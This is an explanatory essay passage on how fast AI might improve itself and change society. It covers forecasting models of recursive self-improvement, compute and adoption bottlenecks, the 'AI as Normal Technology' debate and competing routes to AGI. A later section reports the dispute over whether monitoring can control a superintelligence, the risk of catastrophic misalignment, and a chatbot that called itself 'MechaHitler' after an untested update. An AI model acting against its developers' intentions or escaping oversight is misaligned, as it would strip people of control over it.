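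The new model divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Coding matters less with each stage because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so the main way to speed up further is to get more out of each experiment.

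With Lifland's median settings, better taste isn't enough to make progress accelerate by itself, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. After allowing for things the model leaves out, he put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offered an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. In it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected that changing a single setting in the larger model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That setting controls whether each doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can do is easier than the last.

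In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged the same weakness and added two other ways of estimating the date, one by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

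Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. No forecaster's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by then at 4% or higher. They now all expect an AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

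They reached the 2027 date for the automated researcher by comparing several methods.

| Method | Date for an AI that can replace all AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
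| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since several of the methods rely on evidence from the same company. The last method also keeps only the runs that match an observation, which makes sense if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. But the observation was very unlikely under the model, which might mean that the model itself is flawed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. The date also becomes later if they require the runs to match the smaller speed-up in May 2026 too.

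Between April 2025 and November 2026, the group moved its forecast dates several years later and then most of the way back. Some of these changes came from fixing the model and others from new evidence. The ranges are therefore a better guide to what the forecasters know than any median, though even the August ranges gave little indication of the changes that followed.

### Software alone, or chips and factories too

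The feedback equation so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. A software intelligence explosion could be so fast because companies can run a better algorithm on the hardware they already have, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. Such an explosion would also weaken most proposals for regulating AI, since these track computing hardware and software improvements could produce much more powerful AI without any new chips.

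A second loop involves hardware. AI designs better chips, the chips run more AI, and that AI designs the next generation of chips. If AI and robots also build the chip factories and power stations, the loop includes much of the physical economy. Each round takes longer than in software, but growth can continue after software has stopped improving.

Past returns to chip research have been high. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. These figures may be too high, because they include savings that came from manufacturing experience and larger factories rather than research.

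In the simplest version of the combined loop, the two values of r add together, because the amount of work AI can do is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the power of the hardware, and research improves both. If r were 0.8 for software and 5 for hardware, the total would be 5.8, far above the threshold. But this assumes that a company can replace its chips as soon as someone designs better ones. In practice, manufacturing delays would limit the pace of progress for some time.

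The hardware loop therefore matters most when the software loop slows down. Lifland's odds of a takeoff within three years are higher than his model's figure, partly because the model leaves out automated chip-making. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. On this view, a software r below 1 would lengthen a takeoff from months to years but wouldn't prevent it.

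### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips. The software loop multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, having a thousand times as many of them may achieve very little.

How much research output rises when only labour increases depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Suppose research output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labour and K is computing power, both starting at 1. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. The table shows what happens to output when labour increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same.

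| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 (labour substitutes easily) | 266 times |
| 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0) | 32 times |
| 0.5 (labour substitutes poorly) | 2 times |

In the last case, even a millionfold increase in labour would only double output.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data from four AI companies. Labour and computing power were easy substitutes in one version of their model, but poor substitutes in another that allowed for the possibility that the most useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The data could therefore support either side, depending on how large experiments have to be.

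The objection also affects the estimates of r, because computing power was growing rapidly in the years they cover. Image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months, so an r of 1.4 implies that the number of researchers doubled about every thirteen months. But the computing power used to train notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. If computing power for experiments grew at that rate and contributed half of the research effort, total effort doubled about every eight months, which lowers r to about 0.9.

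Progress would also need a higher r to accelerate. If labour and computing power count equally, with an elasticity of 1, and only labour grows, r has to be above 2. Either of Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments alone would raise r from 0.9 to about 1.8, so passing 2 would take both, which together would raise it to about 3.6. The equal weighting is invented for illustration, but it shows how much the case for a software explosion can depend on two rough adjustments.

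Eth and Davidson first reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This is true, but algorithms were also improving in this way during the years used to estimate r, so the historical value of r already includes that benefit.

Their other replies concern what a very large workforce could do differently:

- It could find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.
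- It could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- It could concentrate on methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools, or look for an approach to AI that hardly uses them at all.

These are reasons to think labour can substitute for computing power better than it has in the past, when companies had little reason to economise on experiments this way. The GPT-4 example is less helpful than it seems because specific abilities are harder to predict than averages.

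The AI Futures Project accepts much of the objection but expects the acceleration to come from better research taste. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. If AI taste keeps improving beyond that of the best humans, the same chips will produce more and more progress.

A simulation by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, suggests a limit to how much greater intelligence can speed up research. Luuk treats intelligence as the probability of picking the best available hypothesis to test, with a random choice the rest of the time. If an ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time, a perfect one can be at most ten times as fast, no matter how hard the problem is. The time needed for testing also limits speed. In the simulation,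 a perfect researcher finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, but took 902 when each test lasted a hundred times as long.

Luuk mainly argues against the idea that superintelligence could rapidly invent new physical technology, and he accepts that his limits are weaker in purely digital fields, which include AI software. His ceiling also depends on the assumption that every researcher has the same list of hypotheses and needs the same time per test. A better researcher might think of a hypothesis that isn't on anyone's list, or find a test that takes an hour instead of a week. Even so, Luuk's model shows that the forecast of accelerating taste eventually depends on better ideas or faster tests, because choosing from a fixed list can improve only until the choices are perfect.

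Training time is a related obstacle, because many improvements help only after the company has trained a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs too. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its takeoff model in August 2026, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

### Harder ideas and Thorstad's critique

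The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires growth to accelerate over a long period, that such growth would be extraordinary, and that defenders of the claim have not given correspondingly strong evidence.

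One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Even if AI supplied many more researchers, the rising difficulty could offset their work.

The equation already accounts for rising difficulty through the exponent β. The outcome depends on whether difficulty rises faster than the workforce, and the history of chips is a poor example for Thorstad's argument. The estimates of r for hardware, 5 to 7, come from the same decades of rising research costs. The number of researchers grew greatly, but the cost of computing fell even faster. If AI software behaved like chips, and more AI meant proportionally more research, the loop would accelerate. This answers Thorstad's argument about difficulty, but not the doubts about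 whether r for software is that high.

He also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. Doubling the efficiency of AI software may therefore increase its intelligence by much less than a factor of two.

Eth and Davidson's definition of software avoids part of this difficulty. They count a new ability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would, so software can double without anything like IQ doubling. Intelligence could accelerate even if each doubling added only a fixed amount to it, because the doublings could get faster. At r = 3, the first five doublings take about fifteen months, and the fifth takes less than one month. But the definition makes r harder to estimate,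 because nobody has measured how many copies a new ability is worth. The historical data mostly cover efficiency, the easiest part to measure.

Thorstad adds that growth runs into physical limits and bottlenecks. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but they disagree with Thorstad about how much progress would come first. The comparison with the human brain is only weak evidence on that question.

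His critique is most damaging to claims about the late stage of the process, when AI far surpasses human intelligence. Someone who expects AI to squeeze several years of progress into one can accept most of the critique, because a loop that starts quickly can achieve that much even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, and the second year about one and a half.

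## The case that society will change slowly even if AI improves fast

Even if AI made five years of progress in one year, hospitals, courts and factories could still work much as before at the end of it. The best-known statement of this slow-diffusion view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

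They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They think people can keep control of AI as a tool, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. Their median forecast is slow change over decades, though they don't attach probabilities to it.

The forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing new model or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough.

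### From invention to everyday use

They divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages, and the last two make up diffusion. The table follows Narayanan's World Bank slides, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
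| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without the tool | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to turn into a test are also the least like professional work, so people who follow benchmarks overestimate AI's practical effect.

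Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to change together. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories, which needed new ways of organising work as well as new motors. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

### Costly mistakes

AI can often do a task but not do it reliably, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, it will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. That rate may be good enough for writing a first draft but not for processing payments.

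The severity of a mistake therefore matters as much as its frequency. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan says he found AI tools for writing research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web. A wrong purchase costs the user money, whereas a reader can ignore a bad paragraph in a report.

Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations are especially cautious about software that makes decisions about people. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what an individual will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals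 used it.

These examples are stronger evidence that adoption is slow in high-stakes work than that it is slow in general. They also come from a period when each AI system did one job and a hospital or court had to buy it. A doctor can use a general-purpose chatbot on a phone without the hospital buying it.

### Learning on the job

The obstacles described so far slow the use of existing AI, but Narayanan's "speed limit" also slows the improvement of AI. He thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn many skills by doing real tasks in organisations. That takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

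Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and a firm gives it 100 tasks a day. The developer will see one such mistake every hundred days on average, and will need several times that long to find out whether a correction has worked. If a hundred firms used the product, the developer would see about one a day, but most firms won't buy it until it is reliable, so slow adoption and slow improvement prolong each other.

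Self-driving cars are the main real-world example. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but the process took over two decades. AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone, whereas developers could put more cars on the road only when it was safe.

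Much of what an organisation knows is also a trade secret, or something its staff have never written down. When AI has to discover new knowledge, it may need experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't and shouldn't let such experiments expand quickly just to speed up AI.

The argument is weakest where AI can learn skills outside the real settings in which it will use them. Narayanan accepts that it would count against his view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended work, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations. Cotra suspects that unreliability comes mainly from a few missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes. If AI acquired those, it might become reliable at many jobs without long practice at each. Narayanan replied that he expects the gap to close slowly, but that this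 isn't logically necessary.

### How much room there is above human performance

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most important tasks. Chess rewards large amounts of calculation, so computers have a decisive advantage. In other fields, performance is limited by the knowledge available, as in medicine, or by the unpredictability of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In both cases, they think humans are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that no amount of intelligence can remove.

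For example, suppose that everything anyone could know in advance gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. The best possible forecast is then 70%. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0, that forecast has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 60%. A perfect forecaster would do better than one who said 60%, but not by enough to control events.

Even if this limits how good each decision can be, it doesn't limit how many decisions AI can make. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, notes that AI that works only as well as humans could still have a large effect through speed and numbers. Millions of copies of an excellent engineer would matter even if none were better than the original. The slow-diffusion view therefore needs a further reason to think that so much labour would change the world slowly.

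### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instantaneous. The remaining 20 days are unchanged, so the project goes five times as fast. More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Greatest possible speed-up of the whole |
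|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit |

If AI can also do the last 20%, the fivefold limit disappears. Doing those 20 days of work ten times as fast would leave two days, a fiftyfold speed-up overall, and even faster AI would reduce that further. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the last 20% consists of. AI could take over analysis or paperwork, but if the team spends those days waiting for cells to grow or a regulator to meet, smarter AI helps only if it can find a way to avoid the wait.

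The last part of a job to be automated can also be hard to identify. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. But according to Narayanan, forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades, apparently not because radiologists are known to be better than AI at any particular skill. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

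The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. In a 2023 essay, Ramani and Wang imagined an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a growth model around such "weak links". They use the same kind of formula as the one for research labour and computing power, but apply it to all the tasks in the economy:

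Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is assumed to be below 1. If σ is 0.5 and there are five equally important tasks, infinite output of four of them raises total output fivefold.

They then simulated two futures in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation continues as it has in American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

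Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks had been automated in each year. More importantly, both simulations base the pace of automation on the past. They help explain why automating most tasks isn't enough for explosive growth, but they aren't evidence that AI will be slow to automate the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to these weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint.

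Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their case for slow change covers jobs and the economy, while their case about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

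### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims. Its basic objection is that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to invalidate any calculation of what it can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of these points in their guide but declined to address them all because they thought the two sides were mostly talking past each other.

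The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers, because a general system that resembles a human assistant needs little installation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Many of the surveyed doctors, for example, were using AI to transcribe notes.

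Each side has good evidence, but about different users of AI. Cautious hospitals can hold back the growth of the whole economy. But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies can use their own models immediately. The 2025 essay left military AI out of its analysis.

The AI Futures Project questions the speed limit, asking why AI should need so much more practice than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular lessons. If AI could learn from as few examples, self-driving software wouldn't need decades on the road. One commenter objected that learner drivers may be adapting evolved skills, so the lessons may be only a small part of their training.

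Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) develops this reply. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Similarly, AI inside a data centre might invent a much more efficient method of learning and then apply it to ordinary jobs. Companies could gather the data for those jobs in a few months. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research, and that it would also slow progress afterwards because AI would have no human textbooks about the techniques it had just invented.

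This answers the speed-limit argument only if a software explosion comes first. It also reduces the number of examples AI needs without shortening the time each one takes. If patients in a trial must be followed for five years, a perfect learner still has to wait five years for the result, unless it can predict the result some other way.

The two sides also disagree about what self-improvement would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predicted a gradual increase in automated research instead of a single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but expects the increase to become extremely steep. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.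 This concession is substantial because it makes their forecast of slow change depend partly on how AI research goes.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the idea of superintelligence, arguing that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale and that power over the world matters more anyway. The AI Futures Project replies that size is also hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. It sees no reason why possible performance should stop at the human level, and notes that the best human forecasters have kept improving through new methods and tools.

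Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because they never thought biology fixed human ability. People become more capable by using tools, including AI, so better AI will also improve the human teams it competes with. This is a reasonable account of human ability, but it makes their forecasting prediction harder to test. If a team gets most of its accuracy from AI, a tie between the team and AI alone no longer shows that people are close to the limit on accuracy.

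The other three disputes concern safety more than speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI by monitoring it, restricting its access and testing it on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, even if nobody can guarantee that its goals are good. The AI Futures Project accepts this for AI of roughly human ability, but compares controlling a superintelligence to relying on a good password for protection against a national spy agency. It also doubts that companies will be patient, citing an untested update after which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour well-controlled AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially useful. *Lab vs. Life* concludes that their forecast depends partly on a prediction about technology and partly on people choosing to stay in charge.

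Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. It gives the example of early 2020, when many people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide doesn't address this objection, though their earlier essay argued that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates that others can reasonably reject.

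The last dispute is about how far ahead to plan. Narayanan and Kapoor don't describe the world beyond the stage they foresee, because they think it is as unpredictable as electricity was at the start of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project guesses that their view puts this later stage 50 to 100 years away, and says that even if so, people should prepare now, as earlier generations should have prepared for antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They prefer to build resilience, the ability to cope with surprises of any kind.

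### The view in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI progress.

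They place themselves on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects.

- At the top left are people who think superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks away. Kapoor and colleagues include many heads of AI companies, but also some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.
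- At the bottom right are people who treat existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.
- At the top right, where Kapoor and colleagues put STABL, are people who take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously. They say this quadrant has had too little attention.

The bottom left would belong to anyone who takes neither seriously.

Medicine shows how the positions differ. Someone at the top left might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone at the bottom right might answer that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to ask how to speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations or reforming the regulators.

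The biggest change since 2025 is in how Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement. In the guide, they said they hadn't discussed it much because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They also said AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. By November 2026, measuring progress towards it had become one of STABL's four main research questions. They had also come to expect fast improvement in AI, which their argument had previously only allowed for.

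They haven't accepted the AI Futures Project's account of how self-improvement would go. AI has advanced rapidly at tasks where a computer can easily check success, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. This argument updates their 2025 complaint about benchmarks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. STABL plans to repeat the test as models improve.

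The 2025 essay had already called electricity and the internet "transformative", so using the word for AI was not a change of position. The emphasis on bottlenecks and resilience also stayed the same. But the four theses that introduced STABL don't repeat the earlier timescale of decades, and they call for serious reform of institutions. If that reform succeeded, it would remove some of the obstacles that the forecast of slow change depends on. Faster drug trials, for example, would bring the medical benefits of AI sooner even if AI didn't improve any further.

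## Are the two sides describing different technologies?

Someone who pictures a better chatbot will expect AI to transform the world more slowly than someone who pictures an artificial brain that outthinks humanity within a week of being turned on. They might agree about how each machine would change the world and disagree only about which one developers will build. If the whole debate were like this, the two sides would be describing different technologies, and they would do better to argue about how advanced AI will be built than about how fast society can change.

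The AI policy researcher Helen Toner treats the route to advanced AI as one of three central technical disagreements. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025), she asks whether AI is on "a good branch of the tech tree", meaning whether developers can keep building on current methods or will have to go back and start from something else.

### Four routes to advanced AI

The leading AI companies are following the first route, which is to keep improving language models. They start with a neural network that has learned to predict text, then train it to reason, use tools and carry out longer and longer tasks.

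Toner gives several reasons to think this could go a long way. For ten to fifteen years, AI has advanced through small and medium-sized improvements, without needing a new paradigm. Researchers at AI companies spend much of their time looking for methods that keep getting better with more resources, and in 2025 they thought they had several at an early stage. But models still made things up, and they couldn't learn from months of work in one job as a person does. They learned a great deal in training and could keep some notes on the current task, but they had few other ways to learn.

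Change on this route should be gradual at first, because each improvement is modest and people use the weaker models before the stronger ones exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this progression inside one company, whose staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. The later pace depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, so people who expect this route can forecast a takeoff lasting anywhere from months to decades.

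Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a second route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a growing collection of separate AI services. Some would do tasks such as translation or engineering design, and others would develop and test new services. Once the collection could produce a service for almost any task, it would have general intelligence as a whole, even if no single service did. The translation service, for example, could know a lot of history and chemistry without being able to develop AI.

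Drexler also expected recursive self-improvement, but spread across an industry that automated its research one task at a time. He assumed nothing about the pace, and he thought basic research could become very fast while people still controlled how they used the results. He expected superintelligent agents to appear only after superintelligent services, because he thought the agents would be harder to build. A single dramatic arrival is therefore unlikely on this route, but people might not have decades to adjust.

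In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general agent would be too complicated, and that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still thinks his general picture holds, because companies adapt their models to particular jobs. His more recent restatement, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". As a forecast of how companies will build AI, though, the second route has largely merged with the first.

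The third route is the "brain in a box", which the researcher Ben Garfinkel discussed in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). In this scenario, the world has only narrow AI systems until one project suddenly produces a system roughly as general as a human mind. Garfinkel contrasted it with gradual progress, in which many developers improve many systems and general intelligence doesn't arrive on any particular day.

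The brain-in-a-box scenario suggests the fastest takeoff, perhaps months or even days. Society would not have had years of partly automated work in which to adapt, and the new system could start improving its own design at once. But the original version of the scenario is out of date. Millions of people have used language models for many kinds of tasks since 2022, so a much more capable general system would no longer appear in a world that had only spam filters and chess programs.

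On a fourth view, language models will spread everywhere but never become strong AGI, which will arrive suddenly when somebody later discovers a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. Supporters cite the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has a fairly uniform structure yet has let people invent farming, science and rockets. They also argue that the human genome is small, which suggests that the algorithm is simple enough for researchers to find.

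They think language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, and so will struggle to go far beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. Getting it to human level would be hard, but the same process could then take it well past that level with little extra work.

In the boldest form of this view, superintelligence would arrive at most two years after the new method still seemed irrelevant, and possibly almost immediately. Once the method first did something impressive, getting to superintelligence might take no more than about 30 person-years of research, and a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Takeoff would be fast even if AI never did any AI research.

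Christiano's objection to sudden jumps also applies here, because a half-working version of such a valuable invention should have made money first. The reply is that language models can already do most of what a half-working version could do, so it would attract few customers or investors until it overtook them. This explains well why people might overlook the new method, but it gives much less support to the claim that so little work would remain afterwards. That claim depends on guesses about an algorithm nobody has found. Language models may also do much of the searching for the algorithm, in which case its discovery would be part of the research feedback loop on the first route.

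### The agreement about strong AGI

The best evidence that the two sides have different technologies in mind is their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk in November 2025.

The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is strong AGI. As long as AI can do only some tasks, people who lose one task to it can usually move to another. If AI automates part of AI research, the other parts become the bottleneck, and research as a whole speeds up only moderately. Industries hand over work to AI slowly, as they come to trust the systems and reorganize how they work to use them.

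They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. By definition it would learn and adapt at least as well as the best humans, so it would move on to new tasks better than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that in that case their view would have failed or no longer be useful.

So the two sides gave the same answers about a world with strong AGI and a world without it, but differed over which to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

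This supports only part of the claim that the two sides are talking past each other. They do picture different technologies when they imagine 2035. But they still gave dates decades apart after agreeing on a definition, and clearer language can't resolve that difference.

The agreement is also easier to reach because it applies only if companies *deploy* strong AGI within a decade. If strong AGI is already at work throughout the economy by 2035, the slow-diffusion view has already turned out to be wrong. It is harder to agree on what happens if a company has strong AGI in its data centre in 2030 while hospitals and courts carry on as before, and the statement doesn't commit either side to a shared forecast for that case.

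The two sides' agreement about the period before strong AGI also has weak points. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* forecasters added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all. Both sides also expected partial automation to speed up AI research, but not dramatically. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would count against that expectation if a doubling is considered dramatic.

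### What people mean by "AGI"

The joint statement needed the word "strong" because "AGI" alone had come to mean too many things. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that people have watered the term down, and that those who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version. If someone forecasts AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2060, but by "AGI" means only a somewhat better chatbot, then much of the apparent 33-year takeoff is the wait for what another person would call AGI.

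Two people can therefore give the same date and expect very different things. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Ten years ago, they might have expressed the same doubts by saying AGI was a century away. Those doubts are easier to miss now because everyone seems to agree that something called AGI is close.

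In a 2026 essay on the term AGI, Toner compares AGI to a cloud. From far away it was a useful landmark, and nobody needed to know exactly where its edges were. Today's AI is inside the cloud, because it meets some people's definitions but falls well short of others'. She describes three people who each use the term differently. One means an existing chatbot with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. She recommends naming the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as AI that can do all AI research.

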